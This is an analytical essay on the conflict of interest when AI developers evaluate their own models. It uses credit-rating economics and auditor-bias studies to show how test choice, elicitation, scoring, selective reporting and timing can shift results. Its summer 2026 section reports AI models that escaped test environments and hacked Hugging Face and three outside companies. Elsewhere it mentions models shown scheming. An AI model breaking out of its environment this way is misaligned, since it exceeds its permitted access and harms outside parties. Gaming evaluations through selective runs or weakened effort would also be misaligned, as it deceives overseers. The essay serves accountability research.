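# Conflicts of Interest When AI Developers Control the Evaluation of Their Own Models

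## What a conflict of interest in model evaluation is

An AI developer is a company that trains an AI model and sells or releases it. An evaluator measures the model before release, and sometimes during training. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks. A safety evaluation measures whether the model behaves as its developer intends and whether its safeguards hold. The evaluator often works for the developer. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much of the testing still happens inside the companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

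A developer that evaluates its own model has a conflict of interest because it has a financial stake in the results. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the company may have to make the model refuse some requests if it looks very capable at hacking or biology, and may postpone the launch if the model lies or does things nobody assigned to it.

### Conflict, bias, honest error and fraud

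The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which concerns doctors and drug companies, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. In model evaluation, the primary interest is an accurate account of the model. The secondary interest may be revenue, a promotion or the wish to launch before a rival. There is nothing wrong with these interests unless they outweigh accuracy.

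*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* makes explicit that a conflict also requires someone else to rely on the judgement. A developer that tests a model to satisfy its own curiosity has an interest in the answer but no conflict. The conflict begins when customers, regulators or the public act on the result, and it requires no misbehaviour. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* adds that the benefit that creates a conflict may be an avoided harm as well as a gain, which would cover a company hoping to avoid a delay.

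Take an invented case. A developer's safety framework (its published policy on tests, danger levels and responses) commits it to hold back any model that completes 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The test team reports 44. Four different things could be true of that number:

- There is a conflict of interest, because the company loses money at 50 and loses none at 44. This was so before the test began, and it stays so if 44 is exactly right.
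- There may be bias. The team tried four ways of prompting the model, saw 44 and stopped; had it seen 52, it would have spent a week hunting for faulty tasks. Nobody lied, and each decision looked reasonable when the team took it.
- There may be an honest error, such as a network fault that made eight tasks impossible and that nobody noticed.
- There may be fraud: someone deleted eight successful runs.

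A reader cannot tell these apart from the published score alone, but someone with the full records has a better chance. The US Office of Research Integrity handles misconduct in federally funded health research, which covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but excludes honest error. Its *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) advises investigators to compare what the researcher did with accepted practice in the field, look for a pattern across other work and, where there are many allegations, check whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the hypothesis.

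That last check relies on probability. If eight independent mistakes were each as likely to raise a score as to lower it, all eight would lower it about once in 256 cases. But that assumption is shaky for AI tests, since a crashed tool can only lower the score and leaked answers can only raise it. One-sided errors can therefore arise innocently. They can also arise when a team rechecks only its unwelcome results, which biases the errors overall even though each mistake is honest.

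This difficulty is why conflict-of-interest rules mostly don't depend on judging motives. The National Academies committee thought that outsiders could seldom establish a motive, and that a thorough enough inquiry would be intrusive and slow. Judging the decision works little better, because most of the people it affects lack the knowledge, and experts may not reach a conclusion until the harm is done. Many decisions are also close calls, and evaluation involves many of these, such as how many attempts to allow or whether a half-finished break-in counts. Calling something a conflict of interest is therefore a judgement about the situation and doesn't accuse the person in it. Accountants avoid the phrase, and their American professional code refers to threats to "independence" and "objectivity", as the National Academies note.

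### The steps at which someone can shape a result

An evaluation involves a chain of decisions, and a stake in the outcome can enter at any of seven:

1. Choice of test: whoever picks the tasks decides which abilities and faults can show up at all.
2. Access: whoever holds the model decides which version the evaluator gets, with which tools and records, and for how long.
3. Elicitation: the effort that goes into getting the model's best performance, through prompts, tools, further training and computing time, can move a score a long way while the model stays the same.
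4. Scoring: graders decide what counts as success and which failed runs to discard as technical faults.
5. Threshold: someone sets the level of capability or risk at which the developer will add safeguards or hold the model back, and someone rules on whether the model has reached it.
6. Timing: a test that ends after a decision cannot inform it.
7. Publication: someone chooses which results appear, in how much detail and with what explanation.

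Whoever controls one step of an evaluation can undo an evaluator's independence at another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, which includes computing power, data, funding and the models themselves. It examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work, and the records don't show Kenyan researchers running the models. None of the African projects that had authority over design but not infrastructure was more than partially independent. The sample is small, drawn from documents, and mostly concerns evaluators short of resources. The distinction still applies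 when a developer controls access to its model, because an outside group can write every question in a test and still need the developer's permission to run it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that draws on non-public information. The contracts for these assessments are mostly private, and readers of the results rarely learn whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding.

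The timing of a test is complicated because a launch is only one of the decisions it might inform. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the outside evaluator Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training, because they think a test finished in time for the launch can still come months after the company starts using the model itself.

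### Which way the pressure runs

Customers compare models on coding, mathematics and office work, so a developer has an incentive to report high scores in those areas. It also has an incentive to find less evidence that a model could help an attacker or that it ignores instructions, because such evidence brings extra safeguards or a later launch. Brundage and colleagues describe this second incentive inside companies, where safety teams face pressure to narrow the scope of their tests or to sign off early to meet a launch date.

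Often the skill that makes a model valuable also makes it dangerous, as with finding flaws in software. The developer would like that skill to look strong to buyers and weak to whoever checks it against a safety threshold. The obvious way to create this difference is through elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities during a test. A developer could use the best tools and many attempts in the test meant for buyers, but only ordinary effort in the safety test.

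An alarming result that also advertises the model is harder to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos to the public because, it said, the model was too good at finding security flaws. It gave access to 11 organisations instead. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called this marketing through fear. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling shelters for $100 million to customers the seller chooses. OpenAI is Anthropic's chief competitor, so Altman has his own interest in the matter, though he conceded that some of the safety concerns would be legitimate.

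Leicht, who had no rival product to sell, had already argued in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can benefit from frightening evaluation results. Such results attract press coverage and suggest broader capability, since a model that can plan an attack can presumably plan other things. Developers can promote these findings through the access they grant evaluators and what they feature in a system card, the document they publish alongside a model.

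*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) makes the opposing case. It argues that researchers with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half put at least a 10% chance on human extinction or something comparably bad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, because a sincere person can still profit from a frightening score, and because Alexander defends warnings about AI in general rather than the scores of particular models.

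What helps is to ask what a given result sets off. Below a threshold, a higher danger score costs the developer nothing and may impress buyers. At the threshold it costs a delay. The pressure should therefore run upward as far as the line and then turn against crossing it, and the most profitable report of all describes formidable abilities together with safeguards good enough to ship. Mythos fits this badly. Anthropic reported the alarming ability and gave up general sales, at least for a time. Perhaps the publicity was worth more than the sales, but nobody outside the company can do that sum, and a theory that explains both outcomes after the fact explains neither. The safer reading is that downward pressure on dangerous-capability results is a tendency with exceptions. On safety findings it should be steadier, since few buyers want software that disregards its instructions. (Leicht would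 object even here: he thinks OpenAI's claims to be approaching human-level general intelligence gained from results that showed its models scheming.)

### How large the stake is

Suppose a hypothetical developer takes in $60 billion a year and a new model would increase that by 10%.

$$\frac{0.10 \times \$60\text{ billion}}{12\text{ months}} = \$0.5\text{ billion per month of delay}$$

At that rate, delaying a launch by one week for more testing would cost the developer about $115 million. That figure is revenue, not profit, and it assumes that the extra income starts in full on launch day and that income lost to a delay is never recovered. The true cost is lower if customers wait and higher if they sign with a competitor and stay there. The person running the test does not receive this money but does face a manager's deadline. Still, the National Academies committee cites research in which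 small gifts swayed decisions, sometimes without the recipient's awareness, and the sums here are much larger.

Employees do not all respond to financial incentives in the same way. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about an Axios report with more than two dozen sources, relays that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models are safe to release, and that some of them question whether to train new ones. The company's freedom to release a product at all is at stake in that debate, and the people arguing for caution are its own employees.

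### Who the evaluators are

"Independent" can mean several things, so it is more useful to ask who employs, selects, and pays the evaluator, and who gives it access to the model. The table lists the typical answers.

| Evaluator | Employer | Who pays | Who selects | Who admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Firm under contract | The firm | Developer | Developer | Developer |
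| Research nonprofit | The nonprofit | Donors, sometimes with help in kind from developers | Both sides, by agreement | Developer |
| Embedded assessor, an outsider working inside the developer | Outside organisation | Varies | Developer, at least in part | Developer |
| Government institute | The state | Taxpayers | The state | Usually the developer |
| Outsider testing a released product | Own institution | Own funds or donors | The outsider | Nobody, beyond the terms of use |

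Real organisations can fit more than one row of the table. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gets early access to models at OpenAI and Anthropic and receives computing credits from developers. The startup Gray Swan says it funds its own public assessments and keeps editorial control, but it has also built safety tests with Nvidia, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. When OpenAI admitted four outside assessors in November 2026, it kept the right to approve each team member in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

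The organization that writes a test can also be different from the one that runs it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests written by governments, by governments with contractors, by third parties on grants, and by the AI companies themselves. If a state institute runs a company's test, the institute does the scoring, but the company has still written the test.

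Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Brundage and colleagues write that third-party assessors may be free of them, which is fair in comparison with a developer's staff. But *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces overlapping boards among the best-known evaluators and funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that pays for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for the same ties. If donors who fear catastrophe influence results at all, they presumably push them towards alarm. That is a conflict of interest under the definition above, but it would bias results in the opposite direction from the developer's.

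### The argument

The case against leaving evaluation to developers has four premises.

1. Results affect the developer's revenue or its freedom to release.
2. People with such a stake who control a measurement tend to shift it.
3. Reputation, liability and competition correct this only partly.
4. AI developers control enough of the steps for this to happen.

Developers who control the evaluation of their own models are therefore likely to test them less rigorously or too late. Less rigorous testing includes using easier tasks, weaker elicitation or lenient scoring, and raising thresholds as models approach them. Testing is too late when the result arrives after the decision it should have informed.

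The first premise is the least contentious, apart from the caveat about advertising. The second is a claim about people in general, and supporting it requires both a mechanism that would explain it and evidence from industries older than AI.

On the third, events in the summer of 2026 gave evidence for both sides. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, whose security team had noticed suspicious activity. Anthropic then searched its records and disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, stress that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true, but Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing failure that it had missed at the time, which self-interest does not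 easily explain. Something was correcting the incentive, though how reliably it works remains an open question. Brundage and colleagues doubt that competition in particular can correct it, because a careless developer can make similar claims to a careful one while spending less on precautions.

The fourth premise requires developers to control enough of the steps, not all of them. Developers do not dispute that outsiders add something. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, lists methodological independence among the benefits of third-party assessment. Its member firms use such assessment "where appropriate", and they decide when it is appropriate.

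*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that self-evaluation is "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety. Part of its evidence is that attackers slipped malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025, which testing before release could not have detected. But an evaluator with no stake in the results would also have missed those attacks if it had tested at the same stage. The attacks show a limit of testing once and early, and are little evidence about incentives.

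The four premises support only a tendency, which may turn out to be absent. The cleanest test is a back-check, in which a second party with no stake in the result repeats the measurement. If back-checks consistently agreed with developers' own figures, that would seriously weaken the argument. Disagreement is harder to interpret because outsiders usually have less time and more limited access. An outsider who elicits a model's capabilities poorly will report a less dangerous model than the developer did, which is the opposite of what a conflict of interest would predict and has nothing to do with either party's honesty.

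## Why a stake in the result shifts a measurement

The second premise of the argument is that people who control a measurement tend to shift it towards the result they gain from. They may knowingly misreport it, take several honest measurements and publish the best one, or lean towards the profitable answer without noticing. The right remedy depends on which of these is happening, because a fine for lying does little to stop someone who believes the number, and replacing the evaluator doesn't help if the evaluator was honest.

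Economists developed much of the theory of payment and selection to explain credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors rely on the grade, but the issuer (the company or bank selling the debt) usually pays for it.

### Payment for a favourable report

Suppose an evaluator has evidence that a product is bad. A favourable report would earn it a fee $f$. An unfavourable one would earn nothing, because no client pays to publish bad news about itself. The evaluator also expects future income worth $V$ today, and loses all of it if somebody exposes a false report, which happens with probability $p$. Lying is then worth $f + (1-p)V$ on average and honesty is worth $V$, so honesty pays only when

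$$pV > f$$

With $f = 1$ and $V = 9$, the chance of exposure must exceed 1/9, or about 11%, for the evaluator to be honest. If the fee triples and $V$ stays the same, it must exceed 3/9, or about 33%. An evaluator facing a 20% chance of exposure would be honest at the lower fee and lie at the higher one. If the fee tripled permanently, however, $V$ would triple too, and the threshold would return to about 11%. The temptation to lie is greatest when current income is unusually high compared with what the evaluator expects to earn later.

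*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) derives a condition of this form and shows what determines $p$. In its model, investors can catch a lie only when the investment defaults. The chance of exposure, $p$, is therefore the chance that the rater is right to think an investment is bad, multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. If the rater is right 80% of the time and 20% of bad investments default, the chance of exposure is 16%, and the rater stays honest at a fee of 1. In a boom, the default rate for bad investments might fall to 10%. The chance of exposure is then 8%, and the same rater does better by lying for the same fee.

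The fee depends on how many buyers trust ratings. To illustrate the model with invented prices, suppose every buyer will pay 9 for one unit of an unrated security. Buyers who trust a good rating will take two units at 10 each, while buyers who understand the rater's incentives will refuse to pay 10. Without a rating, the issuer earns 9 per buyer. With an inflated rating that half the buyers trust, it earns an average of 10 per buyer, so it will pay the rater up to 1. If 60% of buyers trust the rating, the issuer earns 12 and will pay up to 3. This ten-point rise in trust triples the maximum fee and raises the break-even chance of exposure from 11% to 33%. Bolton and colleagues expect more trusting buyers in booms, when investors have less reason to do their own checks, so a boom can raise the reward for lying while also lowering the risk.

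Bolton and colleagues take the value of reputation as given. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) let it depend on the rater's record, and find that reputation keeps the rater honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, the rater is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. In *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings*, Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2012) describe this result as a cycle in which the rater builds trust by being accurate and then takes advantage of it. If that's right, a history of accurate ratings is weaker evidence than it seems that the next rating will be accurate.

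Fulghieri and colleagues also find in their model that raters inflate ratings more during economic expansions. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, tie the value of a reputation to economic conditions, including fee income, default rates and competition for analysts. These models share many assumptions, so their agreement shouldn't count as several independent findings. They show that a rater can care about its reputation and still inflate ratings, and that how much it inflates them can change even if the rater's character doesn't.

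In Bolton and colleagues' model, ratings are distorted because the rater's fee depends on the rating it gives. If the issuer must pay before the rater reaches a view, and regardless of what that view is, the rater tells the truth. They warn, though, that an upfront fee may also weaken the rater's reason to spend money on finding out the truth, so an evaluator with no motive to lie may still do a cursory job.

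### Selection among honest results

*Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that ratings can be inflated even if every rating agency is honest. In their model, an issuer obtains several ratings and discloses only the most favourable one, a practice called ratings shopping. Each agency's rating is right on average, but the published rating is too high on average because the issuer picked the highest.

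The size of the effect follows from probability alone. If several independent measurements have the same normally distributed noise, the expected value of the best one exceeds the truth by 0.56 standard deviations with two measurements, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. For example, consider a model that solves each of 100 unrelated tasks with probability one half. Its expected score is 50, and luck alone gives that score a standard deviation of 5 points:

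$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$$

| Tests run | Gain from choosing the best, in standard deviations | Expected highest score | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8 | 47.2 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 54.2 | 45.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7 | 42.3 |

When a low score favours the developer, it can benefit from reporting the lowest of several runs. In the invented case above, the developer had to hold back any model that completed at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. A model with a true average of 52 should reach that threshold in most runs. If the developer runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, the reported figure will average about 48.

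These gains assume that the errors are independent. Repeated tests often share flaws, such as faulty tasks or badly configured tools, and choosing among results gains nothing from an error that is identical in all of them. If three quarters of the variance comes from shared flaws, the gains in the table halve.

They also depend on the amount of noise, which is central to Skreta and Veldkamp's explanation of why inflated ratings appeared when they did. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so payment by issuers can't by itself explain a bias that emerged decades later. They attribute the bias to assets becoming more complex. Agencies give similar ratings to simple assets, so issuers gain little by shopping for ratings until assets are complex enough for the ratings to differ. In the example above, a standard deviation of 1 point would reduce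 the gain from ten tests to 1.5 points. An open-ended test of whether a model could help plan an attack should therefore leave more room for selection than a long multiple-choice exam with settled answers.

A reader who knew that a score was the best of ten could subtract 7.7 points and be right on average. Shopping misleads people who don't know how many results there were, or who know and fail to adjust. Fulghieri and colleagues note that economists disagree about whether investors adjust: Skreta and Veldkamp assume that investors don't fully correct for shopping, while Sangiorgi and Spatt, in a rival model with fully rational investors, find that the inflation does no harm. A later version of the model by Bolton and colleagues includes a recommendation that raters disclose every rating they produce, which would at least show readers how many there were.

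Adding a second evaluator protects the public only if the public sees both results. Bolton and colleagues find that investors can be worse off with two rating agencies than with one, even if the agencies are equally honest in both cases, because the issuer has more opportunities to shop for a favorable rating.

Choosing the best result is sometimes right, however. A capability evaluation usually seeks the most a model can do, so if ten prompts really differ in how well they draw out its abilities, the best prompt gives the most relevant score. Problems arise when a developer treats a lucky run as a better prompt, or when effort is uneven in the way described earlier. If the score for customers is the best of ten runs and the safety score comes from a single run, luck alone would produce an average gap of 7.7 points between two honest measurements of the same model. A developer could do the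 same with whole models by testing several variants privately and publishing the score of one.

### Bias that the evaluator does not notice

An evaluator who would never knowingly trade accuracy for a fee may still give the convenient answer. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that most professionals are unaware of how pressure on their conclusions gradually builds up, a process they call "moral seduction". Their main example is the auditor, who certifies a company's accounts for investors but is paid by the company. They advise scepticism when auditors vouch for their own independence. An auditor who hasn't noticed their own bias would sincerely make the same claim as an unbiased one.

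*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this on 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States. Each auditor read the same five cases about questions that accounting rules didn't clearly settle, such as whether a company should record revenue now or later. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor who was considering investing in it. All then judged whether the company's accounts complied with the rules.

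Auditors in the first group approved 29% of the accounts on average, and those in the second approved 21%. If the role had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 1 in 27 experiments ($p = .037$). The client was imaginary, and the auditors didn't have to defend their answers to anyone. They also had reason to be careful: the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

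The auditors also gave their own view of the correct accounting. Those working for the company gave more favourable figures, but Moore and colleagues report that this difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = .081$). (The test statistic printed beside it implies a p-value of about .046, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.) Some auditors had to decide on the right accounting before they saw the company's version, which made no detectable difference. This suggests that asking for a blind first judgement may not remove bias, although an experiment of this size could easily miss a small benefit.

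This first experiment can't separate unconscious bias from deliberate loyalty, since an auditor might have knowingly answered as a helpful auditor would. To address this, Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment with 112 paid volunteers in groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated over a company. The advisers first gave public valuations, then private ones that only the experimenter saw. They earned an extra $3 if their private figure came within $3 million of a valuation by eight accounting and finance professors, or they could choose a $6 bonus with half the margin of error.

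An adviser who knowingly exaggerated in public had no reason to do so in private and a small reason to stop. Yet the private valuations still favoured the client, both in this experiment and in a third that varied how close the adviser and client were. Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their biased assessments. One explanation they discuss is that people who have just argued for one side find its arguments easier to remember. The result is hard to explain as deliberate lying, although three dollars may not have motivated much careful thought and the volunteers weren't professional valuers.

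The auditors showed a modest bias of 8 percentage points on cases that the researchers had chosen for their ambiguity. If the people scoring an AI test had the same bias, and 20 of its 100 runs were ambiguous, the score would shift by 1.6 points. That would matter mainly near a threshold, unless the same bias also affected the choice of tasks, the effort put into elicitation and the decision about when to stop testing.

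### The reputation defence

Rating agencies have a serious reply to the charge that payment corrupts them. Issuers buy ratings only because investors believe them, and an agency that lost investors' trust would have nothing else to sell. Standard & Poor's told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2002 that its ratings business depended wholly on the market's continued confidence, as Bolton and colleagues recount.

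The honesty condition can strongly favour this defence. Suppose a rater has 100 customers who each pay 1 a year, and exposure would cost it ten years of income. Ignoring interest, $V$ is then 1,000. If a single fee of 1 is at stake, honesty pays whenever the chance of exposure is above 0.1%, even without regulation or an appeal to the rater's conscience.

Some formal models support the defence. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, find that reputation makes ratings reflect sound assessments once all parties have adjusted to one another's incentives, although some distortion remains because the buyers of ratings need not reveal them. Fulghieri and colleagues find that a rater can even profit from issuing bad ratings that nobody ordered, because doing so shows investors that it can resist the temptation to inflate. (It also frightens other issuers into paying for a rating, which is less admirable.)

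The defence weakens when errors surface late. A loss of 9 that arrives in five years is worth about 5.6 today at a discount rate of 10% a year, which raises the break-even chance of exposure from 11% to 18%. An individual employee may never face the loss. *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted* (Lynch, 2009) quotes a 2006 email in which a manager at a rating agency hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters".

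It also weakens when the evaluator depends on a few repeat clients. Bolton and colleagues cite a sample of securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business, or nearly 7% each on average. In the example of the rater with 100 customers, a client of that size would be worth about 67 over ten years. If an honest rating would drive that client away for the whole period, the break-even chance of exposure rises from 0.1% to about 7%.

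Finally, the defence works only if buyers can recognise a bad rating. They often can't, because a single default might be bad luck. Fulghieri and colleagues' model assumes that investors can't perfectly distinguish an inflated rating from an accurate one followed by misfortune. Lynch reviews evidence that many investors can't adjust for the bias even when they know about the conflict. Others may have little reason to try. Bolton and colleagues mention fund managers whose pay barely depends on how an investment performs, and rules that restrict managers to highly rated securities. Such rules can make a dubious rating as useful to a buyer as a sound one.

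### When the developer is its own evaluator

The models of fees and rival agencies don't directly describe a developer that tests its own model, because it pays no outside evaluator and can't threaten to take its business elsewhere. The honesty condition still applies if $f$ is what the developer gains from a favourable result and $V$ is what it would lose if someone exposed a false one.

The hypothetical developer in the previous section lost $0.5 billion for each month of delay. If a false safety result saved it two months, $f$ would be $1 billion. With a 5% chance of exposure, honesty would pay only if exposure cost more than $20 billion, or a third of the company's annual revenue. A scandal could plausibly cost more than that or much less, and any real developer would have to guess both the probability and the loss. Still, the example shows that the sum at stake can be far larger than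 a fee for testing.

A rating agency that loses its credibility has nothing left to sell, but a discredited developer still has a useful model. Customers can find out within days whether that model writes good code, but they can't easily find out whether it would help someone build a weapon. Concern for reputation should therefore do more to keep a developer's claims about ordinary usefulness accurate than its claims about danger. However, a developer suffers some of the harm when its own model misbehaves, through lawsuits, lost customers or a break-in on its own network, so it has a reason to want accurate results for internal use, even if it would prefer to publish more flattering ones.

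Selecting favourable results doesn't require paying anyone, so the problem applies fully to developers that test their own models, and selection is probably easier there than in the market for ratings. A rating agency knows that an unfavourable rating exists even if the issuer drops it, but outsiders can't learn that a developer's staff ran a test ten times unless the company keeps records and shows them to somebody.

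If an imaginary client was enough to unconsciously bias experienced auditors, a real employer could presumably bias its own evaluators more. But evaluators may also feel loyal to something other than the company's revenue goal. Parekh's account of worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that some staff identify strongly with the cause of caution, which could bias their judgement towards alarm. The experiment on auditors can't show which loyalty would have more influence, because each auditor had only one.

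## What credit ratings show

Rating agencies have graded borrowers for more than a century, and many of those borrowers have since repaid or defaulted. Economists can use this record to check whether evaluators shift their judgement towards the answer that earns them money, and by how much.

### What a good rating is worth

Credit ratings run from AAA down to D, which means default. Plus and minus signs subdivide most grades, and each step on the scale is called a notch. John Moody introduced the first securities ratings in 1909. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) reports that he sold them in a printed volume and that no regulation depended on them. Issuers began paying for ratings in the 1970s. The usual explanation is that investors could copy a published grade without paying for it, while issuers benefited whenever anyone read a good one.

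Regulation increased that gain. US authorities wrote ratings into financial rules in the 1930s and again in the early 1970s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission began to give certain agencies official recognition. American insurers, for example, must hold capital (money of their own that can absorb losses) against the bonds they own, and the amount depends on the rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, gives the charges:

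| Rating of the bond | Capital required per $100 |
|---|---|
| AAA to A- | $0.40 |
| BBB+ to BBB- | $1.30 |
| BB+ to BB- | $4.60 |
| B+ to B- | $10 |
| CCC+ to CCC- | $23 |
| Lower | $30 |

An insurer with $100 million of BBB- bonds must hold $1.3 million against them. If the rating falls one notch to BB+, the requirement rises to $4.6 million, although a fall from BBB to BBB- would not change it. A borrower whose rating is near a cutoff where the requirement jumps has far more reason to want a lenient rater than a borrower in the middle of a band. Developers are in a similar position when a model's danger score is close to a threshold in their safety framework.

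### Clients who buy other services

In 2010, India's securities regulator ordered rating agencies to disclose which of the companies they rated also bought other services from them, such as advice on managing risk. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) matched these disclosures to the ratings of 7,083 firms between 2010 and 2015. Of those firms, 473 had bought other services at some point.

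The clients' ratings were about three notches higher than those of other firms in the same industries. Most of that gap arises because large, profitable companies tend to be safer borrowers and also buy more advice. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same firm in the same year. An agency that sold the firm other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't, after allowing for how strict each agency was that year. This is only about a tenth of the original gap, so comparisons between different clients can be misleading.

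The gap was about one notch for firms that had conflicting ratings and that an agency they didn't pay had rated just below an important regulatory threshold. Baghai and Becker advise caution about this figure because they chose these cases partly for the unpaid agency's fairly low rating, and that choice may account for some of the gap.

Clients who paid more also got higher ratings. Baghai and Becker say that doubling the payment corresponds to about 0.4 notches, but this looks too high. Their regression has a coefficient of about 0.4 on the natural logarithm of one plus the payment in millions of rupees. The median client paid 0.52 million, so a doubling would correspond to only about an eighth of a notch:

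$$0.404 \times \left[\ln(1 + 1.04) - \ln(1 + 0.52)\right] \approx 0.12$$

Among firms with the same rating, those that bought other services from the agency that rated them defaulted about 1 percentage point more often in the following year. The average default rate was 3.8%. If the agency had rated these clients higher because it learned something reassuring while advising them, or because its advice made them safer, they should have defaulted less often than rival agencies' ratings implied, and no more often than other firms with the same rating.

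That default gap is larger than a 0.3-notch favour would produce, since one notch corresponded to about 1 percentage point of default risk in the same data. Some of the gap probably reflects other differences between the firms. Baghai and Becker also can't tell whether agencies knowingly favoured clients or whether clients used the consulting to learn how to satisfy the agencies' models. The second could happen even if the raters were honest, and firewalls between an agency's rating and consulting staff might not prevent it.

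The result may not hold everywhere. Baghai and Becker cite an American study by Butler and Cornaggia that found no statistically significant link between rating fees and ratings, though the study was small and may have missed one.

### A change of payer

Moody's began charging issuers instead of investors in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Between those changes, both agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it charged investors, but rose to the same level once it charged issuers.

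An honest difference in method doesn't easily explain why the gap between the two agencies closed when the payer changed, though it could explain why one had been stricter than the other. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. A general change of method would more likely have affected all its ratings.

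*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) accepts that the ratings rose but disputes what the rise means. It finds that after agencies began to charge issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that investors paid. An issuer may show unpublished figures to an agency it pays, so a more favourable rating can also be better informed.

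Better information could have improved the ratings overall while the fees pushed them upward in doubtful cases. It's also hard to isolate the effect of payment in the early 1970s, because regulators were giving ratings new legal uses at about the same time. The Indian evidence is stronger because it compares agencies under the same rules in the same year, and the favoured clients did worse.

### Adjustments outside the rating model

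Before the financial crisis of 2008, agencies rated huge quantities of collateralised debt obligations, securities that bundle loans or bonds and pay some investors before others. The agencies used statistical models for this, but their analysts could adjust the results. Griffin and Tang (2012) compared published ratings with what the agency's own model supported. Because both came from the same agency, honest disagreement between agencies cannot explain the differences.

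Griffin and Tang found that securities with large upward adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. An analyst may have a good reason to overrule a model, but if that were the usual explanation, these securities should have held up as well as the rest. Herpfer and Maturana, in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, summarise the result as agencies adjusting ratings to help clients at investors' expense. They also cite a follow-up by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), which found that agencies facing competition inflated ratings beyond what their models supported.

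Both agencies later settled with the US Department of Justice over such ratings, as Herpfer and Maturana recount. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in February 2015, and Moody's $864 million in January 2017. Both acknowledged that they had not followed their own standards. The statements of facts attached to the settlements describe undisclosed departures from published methods and a reluctance to downgrade failing securities because it could hurt business. These statements are better evidence of motive than a regression, although companies negotiate the wording of a settlement.

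### Loans that cost more after a downgrade

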